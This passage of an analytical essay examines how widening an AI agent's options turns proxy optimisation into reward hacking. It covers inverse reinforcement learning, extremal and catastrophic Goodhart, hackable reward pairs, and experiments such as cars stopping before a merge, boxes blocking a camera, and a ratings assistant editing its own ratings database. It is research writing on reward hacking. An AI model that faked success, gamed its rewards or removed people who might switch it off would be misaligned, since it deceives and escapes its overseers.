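The general theorem needs rewards that can depend on where a step ends up. Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity behind the theorem disappears if the reward depends only on the current state, or on the state and the action. But they also say that nothing can be guaranteed if the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, and that the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. The assistant could not reach a state in training where the database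 was full of edited ratings, so restricting the form of the reward would not determine how much the assistant values that state.

The 2024 paper measures the worst-case ambiguity as a distance between two rewards, from 0, where they order all policies identically, to 1, the greatest possible distance. If the dynamics differ even slightly in a single state, some pair of rewards that fit the same behaviour is at distance 1, or arbitrarily close to it, in the new environment. The same is true if the dynamics stay the same but the new agent discounts future rewards at a different rate, provided that actions affect what happens.

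These theorems show that a badly wrong reward exists among those that fit, but not how likely a learning algorithm is to find it. In the example with X and Y, the second reward needs values in the hundreds to explain behaviour that a reward of 4 explains equally well. If X came up 51% of the time in deployment, reaching an average of 100 would take values of about 4,800. Many learning methods penalize large values and would not produce such a reward.

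### Undetermined does not mean wrong

A learned reward does carry over under some conditions. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that a reward learned from at least two experts works under any dynamics if the experts share a reward but act under sufficiently different dynamics. The paper also gives a condition under which a reward learned from a single expert still works after small changes in the dynamics.

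Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments to see demonstrations in. It first tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled or objects dropped, and that the expert acts nearly optimally with a known amount of randomness. Under these assumptions, the largest gap between the learned behaviour and the best possible behaviour in any available environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In their tests, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives, and its reward generalized best to environments it had not seen.

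For environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes an error that no amount of data can remove. If no demonstration bears on some part of the reward, that part stays unknown. In the ratings assistant's case, "the database contains false ratings" would have to be one of the known features, and it would have to matter in at least one environment.

Learned rewards have also transferred in practice. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's argument that a reward is more transferable than a copied policy, because even a small change in the environment can make a fixed list of actions useless, while the purpose behind them often stays the same. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes experiments with simulated bodies in which the researchers changed either the body or its surroundings, then trained a new policy on the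 old learned reward without further demonstrations. The reward still helped the new policy do the task. But these experiments kept the task and the number of controls the same, so they are weaker evidence about an agent that gains a new kind of action.

Language models also generalize in everyday use. They follow instructions that never appeared in their training data, usually in the intended way. An assistant that has learned to help people may well treat the ratings database as a careful employee would, although nothing in its record guarantees this.

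Generalizing well on most new options may not be enough when an agent chooses among them. Suppose each new option independently has a 1% chance of being a harmful proxy extreme. An assistant with 100 new options would then have a 63% chance of having at least one, and with 500 the chance would be above 99%. A classifier with a 1% error rate on new scans would be an excellent product, but an agent with the same error rate on this many new options would probably rank a harmful one first.

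Assuming that the errors are independent probably makes this estimate too pessimistic for large sets. An assistant that learned to want to help will rank the database edit low, along with most other ways of faking success, while one that learned to want high ratings will rank many of them high. The errors are therefore correlated, and the risk depends mainly on which goal training produced.

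## How a larger set moves the proxy's best option

The third step of the argument is that the wider set, A1, contains proxy extremes that serve the intended goal badly. The database edit is such an extreme by construction, but most of what an agent gains with power is very different. The assistant might get permission to write longer answers, more working hours to divide among its tasks, or enough computing power to draft 1,000 answers instead of ten. These changes widen the option set in different ways, and only some of them make the highest-rated option one that harms users.

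### Further along a known scale

Suppose the assistant chooses only how long to make its answer, and let x be the number of paragraphs. Users add one point to the rating for every paragraph. Longer answers also help them more at first, but the extra reading takes up more and more of their time:

U = x

V = x − x²/20

The company at first limits answers to five paragraphs. If all lengths up to that limit are equally common, U and V have a correlation above 0.99, so a plot of one against the other is almost a straight line. The assistant always writes the longest answer allowed, and the table shows what happens when the company raises the limit.

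| Longest answer allowed | Rating (U) | Real help (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | −40 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 10 paragraphs makes users better off. Raising it to 15 leaves them as well off as they were at 5, and any higher limit makes them worse off. A developer who tried a limit of 8 would see V rise to 4.8 and might reasonably conclude that a limit of 40 would be better still.

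Manheim and Garrabrant trace this kind of extremal failure to a relationship learned from a limited range. The term x²/20 subtracts only 1.25 from the value of a five-paragraph answer, but it subtracts 80 from the value of a 40-paragraph one. The failure also requires a proxy that keeps rising after the goal starts to fall. If users began to lower their ratings after 12 paragraphs, the assistant would stop there, and V would be 4.8.

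One might therefore give an AI a target to hit instead of a quantity to maximize. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* examines this idea with an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient ones 15 and innovative ones 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world yields far more. An AI that maximizes widgets picks the last option. An AI with a target of 15 seems to have no reason to go beyond efficient production.

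The essay's objection is that a target creates a new scale. Suppose the AI's score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets. In a world with random breakdowns, its average score is

−(variance of w) − (average of w − 15)²

A factory that averages exactly 15 with a variance of 4 scores −4. If the AI takes control of its suppliers and builds spare capacity, it might cut the variance to 0.01 and score −0.01. The AI can keep raising its score by making the factory's output more certain, and the essay argues that this could lead it to remove anyone who might interfere. But it can gain at most 4 points in total, and the last improvements add almost nothing. Even a small penalty for using resources would outweigh them, so the conclusion holds for an AI that cares only about hitting the target.

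### New corners

A wider set can also force choices that the agent never faced before. Suppose the assistant spends x hours polishing the style of a report and y hours checking its facts. Readers notice style more than accuracy, but accuracy matters far more to them in the end:

U = 2x + y

V = x + 10y

At first the assistant can spend up to one hour on each task. It spends the full hour on both, which gives a rating of 3 and a value of 11, and no other choice in this set has a higher value. The assistant would do the same if the weights were any positive numbers, not just 2 and 1, because time spent on one task doesn't reduce the time available for the other. Its behaviour therefore shows only that the rating rises with the time spent on each task.

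The company then gives the assistant ten hours to divide as it likes. It can still spend one hour on each task, so the new set of options contains the old one. But an hour spent polishing can now take an hour away from checking, so the outcome depends on the exact weights.

| Polishing (x) | Checking (y) | Rating (U) | Real value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

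The assistant spends all ten hours polishing. The report is worth 10, slightly less than before, although the assistant could have written one worth 100.

The table leaves out the many ways of splitting the hours because the highest rating always occurs at a corner of the set. A linear function, such as 2x + y, changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so its highest value on a line segment is at one end. Every point of a polygon that isn't a corner lies between the ends of some segment within the polygon. The agent can move to one end of that segment without lowering the rating, and repeating this brings it to a corner. If two corners tie for the highest rating, so does every point on the edge between them. The general result, called the fundamental theorem of linear programming, holds in any number of dimensions if the set is bounded and has flat sides.

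The assistant did only slightly worse here than before. With 12 hours, it would have produced a report worth 12, better than the original 11, because polishing has some value too. The harm becomes large when the agent can also use up things that people already had. Suppose the assistant can move up to ten hours from fact-checking the company's other reports to polishing its own. Its highest-rated choice is then x = 20 and y = −10, with a rating of 30 and a value of −80.

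### Variables that the proxy leaves out

Russell (2014) warns in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

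Russell says "often" because leaving out a variable does not by itself push it to an extreme. Suppose the rating depends only on polishing, so that U = x. With a separate limit of one hour on each task, the assistant polishes for an hour and has no reason to prefer any particular amount of checking. With ten shared hours, it spends none on checking, because each hour of checking would leave one less for polishing. An agent pushes an omitted variable to an extreme when doing so raises the proxy.

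Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a result of this kind in 2020. A reader's comment on the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* summarizes their assumptions: people always want more of every feature of the world, and increasing any feature uses up part of a limited budget. If the designer tells the optimizer about only some of the features, the optimizer sacrifices all the others. The commenter finds this unsurprising, since the assumptions rule out improvements that require no sacrifice. In the real world, someone who sleeps on the floor for no reason can move to a bed and be better off in every respect. An AI with more power may find many such improvements, which would raise the omitted features or leave them unchanged. The conflict begins once the AI has used up these improvements and can raise the proxy only by reducing something else.

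### Beyond straight lines

Real problems are rarely linear, and engineers often find the best design somewhere in the middle. Nonlinearity weakens the argument about corners in two ways.

Suppose the boundary of the set is rounded, so that the assistant's limit is x² + y² ≤ 100 instead of x + y ≤ 10. The first few hours spent on one task then take very little time from the other. The highest rating occurs at about 8.9 hours of polishing and 4.5 of checking, which has a value of about 54. The same proxy that gave a value of 10 in the set with corners now improves on the original 11, because it gives checking some weight and a little checking barely reduces the time for polishing. If the rating ignored checking, the assistant would still choose ten hours of polishing and none of checking, so rounding the boundary helps only when the proxy includes the neglected variable.

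The proxy may also curve. If the rating is x times y, a report needs both style and accuracy to score well, and the assistant divides its ten hours equally. If the rating peaks at six hours of polishing, the assistant has no reason to polish for longer, which leaves up to four hours for checking. Russell's warning therefore applies to any proxy that keeps rising as the agent takes more from a variable the proxy ignores, whether or not the rise is linear. The claim about corners applies only to proxies that are linear or curve upward.

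*AGI is likely to be cautious* makes a different objection, that an agent will push variables to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real agent does. But uncertainty alone doesn't stop an agent that maximizes the proxy's average value from going to extremes. If an hour of polishing is equally likely to add 1 or 3 points to the rating, the average is still 2, and the assistant still polishes for ten hours. It would hold back if it thought an extreme choice risked a large loss on the proxy, for example because someone might notice and switch it off. The objection therefore applies to agents that face such a risk, and less to an agent with enough power to remove it.

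### Corners in reinforcement learning

In a standard model of reinforcement learning, the proxy is always linear. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. When there are finitely many states and actions, the possible lists of frequencies form a *polytope*, a shape with flat sides and corners in many dimensions. Its corners are policies that never act at random. A policy's expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that action in that state, so it is linear in the frequencies, and the environment's complexity affects only the shape of the polytope.

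For an assistant that chooses once among three answers, this shape is a triangle. Each answer is a corner, and the points in between are policies that pick among the answers with various probabilities. Access to the ratings database adds a fourth corner, turning the triangle into a pyramid. The new corner has the highest rating.

Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls during training. In the polishing example, suppose the assistant starts with one hour on each task, has ten hours available, and raises its rating by the steepest route, adding two hours of polishing for each hour of checking. The rating and the value both rise until the hours run out, at about 6.3 hours of polishing and 3.7 of checking. The report is then worth 43. After that, the assistant can raise its rating only by moving hours from checking to polishing. Each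 hour moved raises the rating by 1 and lowers the value by 9, until the value has dropped to 10.

Each reward points in some direction. If the directions of the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the polytope raises both rewards at first. When training reaches a flat side, it has to continue along that side, and the new direction may lower the goal reward. The same can happen at each further side. The goal reward is less likely to drop when the angle between the two directions is smaller.

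Karwowski and colleagues measured how often this happens in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. In each environment, they optimized a series of proxies, each less like the true reward than the last, with increasing force. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest it did not, even though nobody had designed the proxies with care. But each experiment used a fixed set of policies, so the figure covers only the effect of harder optimization. It leaves out the effect of new options, which can change the polytope itself, as the database edit does.

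### More draws of the same sort

Some gains in power only give an agent more of what it already had. Suppose the assistant drafts n answers and submits the one with the highest predicted rating, a method called *best-of-n*. More computing power lets it write more drafts, but it writes them all the same way.

Whether more drafts help depends on the errors in the ratings. Suppose first that U and V both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. A draft with a rating of u then has an average value of 0.8u. The highest of ten ratings averages 1.54, so the chosen draft has an average value of 1.23. With 1,000 drafts, these averages rise to 3.24 and 2.59. The assistant would do better if it could observe V directly, but in this case more drafts always help.

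Now suppose that the rating equals the value exactly, except that one draft in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 100 points. The bug is unrelated to the draft's quality.

| Number of drafts | Average value with normal errors | Average value with the rare bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.01 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 3.08 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.89 | 3.24 |

With ten or 100 drafts, the bug rarely appears and the assistant does better than with normal errors. With 1,000 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the bug, in which case the assistant submits a draft that is usually mediocre. With a million drafts, about 1,000 contain the bug, and the assistant picks the best of those. The average value recovers because the bug always adds the same 100 points. If some bugs added 1,000 points, others 10,000, and so on without limit, the assistant would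 keep finding rarer and larger errors instead of better drafts.

### How the tails decide

Statisticians describe this difference in terms of a distribution's *tail*, meaning how quickly the probability of large values shrinks. A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. As *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out, a normally distributed value that is at least 4 standard deviations above average has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above. If the probability of exceeding x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, a value above 4 has a 51% chance of being above 5.

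A draft's rating is U = V + X, where V is the draft's true quality and X is the error. The source of very high ratings depends on how heavy the tails of V and X are. If both are normal, a very high rating most likely comes from a fairly good draft with a fairly large error in its favour. If both have equally heavy tails, it almost always comes from one extreme value, which is equally likely to be V or X. If only X has a heavy tail, the extreme value is almost always X.

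*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about this, both assuming that V and X are independent. The paper models optimization as picking at random among options whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raises the threshold without limit.

In the unfavourable theorem, V has a finite average, the error X has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and V's tail is lighter than X's by more than a factor proportional to the threshold. As the threshold rises, the average value of the chosen options then returns to the average over all options, so optimizing the proxy ends up achieving nothing, an outcome called *catastrophic Goodhart*.

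The favourable theorem assumes that the tail of X shrinks faster than any exponential, as a normal tail does, and that V has a finite average but no upper limit. The average value of the chosen options then grows without limit. This theorem covers the bug that always adds 100 points, which is why the last column of the table recovers.

If V and X are independent, catastrophic Goodhart leaves users no worse off on average than a random choice would. A draft with a higher V can pass a given threshold with a smaller error, so it is at least as likely to pass as a draft with a lower V. The drafts that pass are therefore at least as good on average as all drafts together.

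*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between U and V among the options with the highest proxy scores. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation falls to about zero, so that further optimization is useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative. Most of its theorems also assume that the error is independent of the goal.

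| Goal (V) | Error (X) | Correlation among the top-scoring options |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero past a certain point |
| Normal | Normal | Falls towards zero extremely slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Negative |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Negative |

In a power law, the probability of a value falls as a fixed power of its size. The theorems for power laws apply only if the tails are thin enough for the variance to be finite, and they don't cover a few special cases.

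The correlation can be negative even when the error is unrelated to the goal, because when an error with a power-law tail exceeds a threshold, it tends to do so by an amount proportional to the threshold. Suppose the error's probability density falls as 1/x⁴ and the assistant keeps only drafts with a rating above 10. A draft with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, so its average rating is 15. A draft with a value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 13.5, so its average rating is 14.5. So among drafts that pass, the worse one tends to have the higher rating.

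El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this harmful, meaning worse than milder optimization. In their example with a uniform goal and a power-law error, the average goal value rises as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply and ends near the average over all options. They give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be in such cases. If the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9 over all options, one should keep about the top half, and at 0.99 no fewer than the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of their examples where the goal also had a power-law tail, the harm began only at about the top one in four million, far later than the rule would suggest.

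### When the error depends on the option

The outcome changes if the size of the error depends on how good an option is. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where V is normally distributed and only mediocre options, those with V between −1 and 1, have any error. That error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero for every value of V, yet mediocre options get all the highest proxy scores. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual average value as 0. Direct calculation gives 1, because the better mediocre options need a smaller error to reach the same proxy score. With either figure, the assistant never finds an outstanding draft.

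El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which optimization does unlimited harm. The errors again average zero and have the same variance for every value of V, but their tails are thicker for worse options. As the agent requires higher proxy scores, it chooses options where large errors are most common, and their average value falls without limit.

There is some reason to expect dependence like this in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers people who use an AI to write research plans and keep the plans they rate highly. More complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world, good and bad, and are harder to judge. The same may be true of many options that come with power. But the dependence can also help, since people can check a formal proof reliably however ambitious it is.

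Evidence about the tails of real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and also searched directly for text with extreme scores. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, one test was ambiguous, and the search found nothing extreme enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart. They caution that they could not search all possible text and that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them. Because other researchers found that quality declined when they optimized reward models hard, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on the goal.

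*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these theorems to argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for advanced AI, because the conditions for good outcomes are narrow and nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. The point about the breaking point is fair, since locating it would require knowing how errors behave at scores nobody has seen yet. The claim that the conditions are narrow is weaker, because the theorems show that the outcome depends on the tails but not which tails are common. Being unable to rule out a bad case also does not make it the most likely one.

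### When the boundary decides

The theorems about tails assume there is always a higher proxy score to find. Real options have limits, and the shape of those limits can eventually matter more than the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Garrabrant's model of extremal Goodhart shows this with two correlated normal variables, U and V, where only the points inside a circle are possible.

In an example with a correlation of 0.8 and a circle of radius 3, U² + V² can be at most 9. At first, more drafts lead to higher values of both, along the line V = 0.8U. This line meets the circle at about U = 2.3 and V = 1.9. Beyond that point, a higher U requires moving around the circle towards lower V. V can be at most 1.7 at U = 2.5 and 0.8 at U = 2.9, and it has to be zero at U = 3. An assistant that drew enough drafts would end up close to that point and lose almost everything it had gained on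 the goal.

Points near U = 3 and V = 0, like people of Wadlow's height, are too rare to affect the overall correlation much. An assistant that writes drafts at random would need roughly a million to get close to that point. An agent that can plan for a high proxy score could reach it directly, so measurements from random drafts may be a poor guide to what a better planner will choose.

In this model, the worst outcome is an average one, since V ends at zero. With a different boundary, the option with the highest proxy score could have a very negative V or a very positive one.

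### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a stricter question: could any improvement on the proxy make things worse on the goal? They call a proxy and a goal *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies a and b such that

U(a) < U(b) and V(a) > V(b)

If there are no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*. The pair is unhackable for the assistant's original three answers, because both scores rank them in the same order, but adding the database edit makes it hackable.

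Their main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because the room it ignores is worth no more than either of the rooms it counts.

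The second proxy is safe only for this house. Suppose the robot gains access to a cellar, which is also worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 on the proxy. The robot can now clean the attic, for a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, or the kitchen and the cellar, for a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. The proxy and the true value are now a hackable pair, although the proxy scores for the first three rooms haven't changed.

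Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable pairs are very rare if the agent can use any stochastic policy (one that may choose actions at random). In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a pair is then unhackable only if both scores rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same holds if one considers only the policies that come close to the highest proxy score.

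The geometry of reinforcement learning explains why. Both scores are linear, so each has a direction in which it rises fastest. If these two directions differ at all, some third direction raises one score and lowers the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so from a point inside it the agent can take a small step in any direction and still have a possible policy.

Even the assistant's three harmless answers are hackable in this sense. Suppose it gives the clear answer (8 on both scores) 65% of the time and the vague one (rated 3, worth 2) 35% of the time. Its average rating is 6.25 and its average value is 5.9. Always giving the merely correct answer scores 6 on both, so the mixture has a higher rating but a lower value. An assistant that maximizes ratings would choose neither policy, because always giving the clear answer scores highest on both.

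For any goal and any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being trivial in either way. The proof gradually rotates the goal's direction and stops when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The theorem applies to the set of all policies that never randomize, if there are finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that such a proxy exists, but designers still have to find it, and it may ignore important differences.

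Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, because it counts behaviour that scores badly on the proxy and well on the goal even though an agent is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change along the way. They also stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. If the proxy and the goal are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, they rank about a fifth of all pairs of options in opposite orders. Ten options form 45 pairs, so about nine pairs would be reversed on average, but choosing the option with the highest proxy score still gives a clear gain on the goal.

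Adding options can make an unhackable pair U and V hackable but never the reverse, as long as the old options keep their scores. If a set contains two policies a and b with U(a) < U(b) and V(a) > V(b), any larger set that includes it also contains those policies, so U and V are still hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, developers must limit the possible policies, limit the amount of optimization, or avoid optimizing a reward at all. An agent that gains power undoes the first limit because more policies become available to it.

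### The condition for harm

Harm requires more than a hackable pair. Let a be the option with the highest proxy score in A0 and b the option with the highest proxy score in A1. Ignoring ties, the enlargement makes an agent that maximizes the proxy do worse exactly when

U(b) > U(a) and V(b) < V(a)

The first inequality means that b must be a new option, since nothing in A0 scores higher than a. The second inequality compares b with what the agent used to choose, not with the best it could now choose. With 12 hours to divide, the assistant gave its readers less than half the benefit it could have, but they were still better off than before.

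The first inequality is easy to satisfy when the set grows a lot. If 997 new options are added to three old ones and all have the same distribution of ratings, the highest-rated option is new 99.7% of the time. Whether the change does harm then depends almost entirely on V. In the example with normal errors, the average value of the chosen draft more than doubles when the set grows from ten drafts to 1,000, but the new choice is still worse than the old one about 9% of the time.

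Unlike hackability, harm can disappear as the set grows further. Suppose the assistant that edits its ratings later gains a way to solve users' problems outright, with a rating of 200 and a value of 50. It would then solve their problems instead of editing its ratings, but the edit would still be in its option set and the pair would still be hackable.

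## Experiments that widened what trained agents could do

Researchers have tested whether a wider option set does harm in practice by keeping the proxy fixed and increasing what trained agents could do. In the first systematic attempt, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied what they call optimization power, "the effective search space of policies the agent has access to".

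The experiments made agents more capable in four ways: larger neural networks, longer training, finer actions and better observations. Finer actions give an agent more options. Longer training gives it more time to search the options it already has. A larger network can represent more policies and often learns better, so it may both add options and improve the search.

### Four simulated tasks and nine proxies

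In the traffic task, the agent drives a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic task, it raises, lowers or maintains a city's social-distancing rules, which have five levels. In the glucose task, it gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies. For each task, Pan and colleagues defined a reward for the intended goal, trained agents on a different, proxy reward, and scored them on both.

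| Task | Intended goal | What the proxy changes | Larger networks served the goal worse | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Counts acceleration too lightly | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Counts lane changes too lightly | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
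| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Counts health costs too lightly | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Leaves out political costs | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Counts smoothness too lightly | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalizes shooting | No | No |

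The last two columns show what happened as the networks grew by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In five of the nine pairs, larger networks served the goal worse. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly at a certain network size, along with a visible change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*.

Most of Pan and colleagues' evidence comes from varying network size, because they tested each of the other three factors in only one task. Those other tests can give a different result from the network-size tests. Larger networks did no harm in Riverraid when the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on this kind of proxy, its true reward rose at first and then fell. The agent had the same actions available throughout, so the decline came from better search.

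### Finer actions

The runs with finer actions come closest to the change from A0 to A1. A car's acceleration can be any number, but Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's choice to the nearest multiple of a fixed step before the simulator applied it. With a step of 1, the agent can choose only whole numbers, and with a step of 0.5 it can also choose the halves between them. Halving the step therefore adds options without removing any, though some other reductions, such as from 1 to 0.7, would remove some. The size of the network stayed the same.

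As the actions became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. The extra options therefore did harm, but not through a proxy extreme. Agents with finer control seem to have moved to policies that scored about the same on the proxy but served the goal less well. It is as if the ratings assistant began using a new way to earn a rating of 8 that helped users less than the clear answer did.

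The proxy reward may also have stayed flat because imperfect training kept the agents from finding the better policies that finer control allows. One simulator is not enough to show how often finer control does harm.

Better information had a similar effect in the epidemic task, where Pan and colleagues raised the rate of random testing in the population. The agent kept the same three actions, but more testing let it carry out policies that require enough test results, such as "tighten the rules when 2% of tests are positive." The proxy reward again stayed about the same, and the true reward fell slightly.

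*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes an experiment that narrowed an agent's options instead. The researchers trained an agent to navigate screens, where it could either click on something or declare the task complete. One version learned to declare completion too early or too often, and its attempts became much shorter while its reward rose quickly. The researchers then limited the agent mostly to clicks so that it would concentrate on clicking accurately. This supports the idea that having the harmful option available matters, but the researchers also blame sparse feedback during training, and most useful agents need some way to signal that they have finished.

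### The car that did not merge

The clearest sudden shift happened where cars from a side road join a highway. The goal included a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with large networks stopped their cars before the merge. This raised the average speed by letting highway traffic move faster, but the stopped cars made the average commute much longer.

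For example, using made-up numbers, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 22 metres per second, and the average speed of all 20 is 20.9 metres per second. On a one-kilometre route, every trip takes 50 seconds if the car merges. If it stops, 19 trips take about 45 seconds each and one car is still waiting when a five-minute simulation ends, so the average commute is at least 58 seconds.

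It is less clear that the large networks had an option the small ones lacked. Stopping a car takes little skill, so even a small network could probably have represented that policy. If so, the policy was already among the small networks' options, and the large networks were better at finding it. Either way, a developer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning.

*MONA* (2025) separates the effects of search and options more cleanly. Its agents push boxes around a grid and can cheat by using boxes to block a camera. The researchers varied the training horizon, meaning how many steps ahead the training took into account, and the number of boxes needed to block the camera. When cheating took more boxes, and therefore more steps, they could use a longer horizon without the agent learning to cheat. An agent trained with a short horizon is still able to cheat but does not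 learn to do it.

### Results that depend on the goal

In the epidemic task, the sudden shift was that agents with large networks tightened the rules earlier than agents with small ones, which kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because strict rules without visible signs of infection may cause public unrest. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses the same environment, the proxy reward gives infections a weight of 10, low restrictions 0.1 and smooth changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost, also with a weight of 10. With a much smaller weight on political cost, the early response might have counted as an improvement.

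The glucose result is open to the same objection. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but they used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed the patient wants the cheapest treatment, and estimated that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32. At those prices, preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units, and the larger networks used so much insulin that their treatment cost more overall. Many patients would still prefer that treatment. The agent did neglect cost, as the argument predicts, but the result is harmful only if we agree that the goal should be to minimize cost.

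In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the goal was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which raised both their proxy reward and their game score, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug, which nobody had planted, that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running. They earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting, even though they weren't playing the game. Of all the results in these experiments, this one most resembles the database edit.

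### Good correlations did not prevent the failures

Pan and colleagues found that agents exploited proxies even when those proxies correlated strongly with the true reward. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of an agent, once when training had barely begun and once when the agent reached its highest proxy reward. In most cases it was strongly positive both times, though lower after training.

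The merging task with average speed as the proxy was the exception. Its correlation was negative, so their most vivid example is not typical. A good correlation also seems to give some protection, since the most highly correlated pairs showed no exploitation and the negatively correlated ones showed the most.

How well a proxy correlates with a goal depends on whose behaviour one measures. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, but measured the correlation under a sensible baseline policy. Under the traffic baseline, which drives roughly as people do, higher average speeds clearly go with shorter commutes, so a designer who watched ordinary traffic would have good reason to choose speed as a proxy. In each environment, the correlation broke down once an agent optimized the proxy, and the agent served the goal worse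 than the baseline had. The agents had the same actions as the baseline, so this is again evidence about search.

### Best-of-n as a growing list

Best-of-n is another way to separate options from search. Increasing n adds answers to choose from, but the model that writes them, the reward model that rates them and the rule of picking the highest-rated one stay the same.

The most direct recent measurements use questions with known answers, so the goal is to answer correctly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, write up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model chose among them.

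| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. In the question, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 200 − 100 = 100 pounds. The top-ranked answer explained every step at length, but it took half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and concluded that the difference was 50. On another question, the reward model ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

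Bad reasoning alone probably does not explain the 1.7% score on BIG-Bench Hard, since many of its tasks offer only a few choices and guessing should score higher. The top-ranked laundry answer also did not use the required format for the final number. The reward model may often have picked long answers that never stated their conclusion in the expected form, which would still be a failure to do what the user asked.

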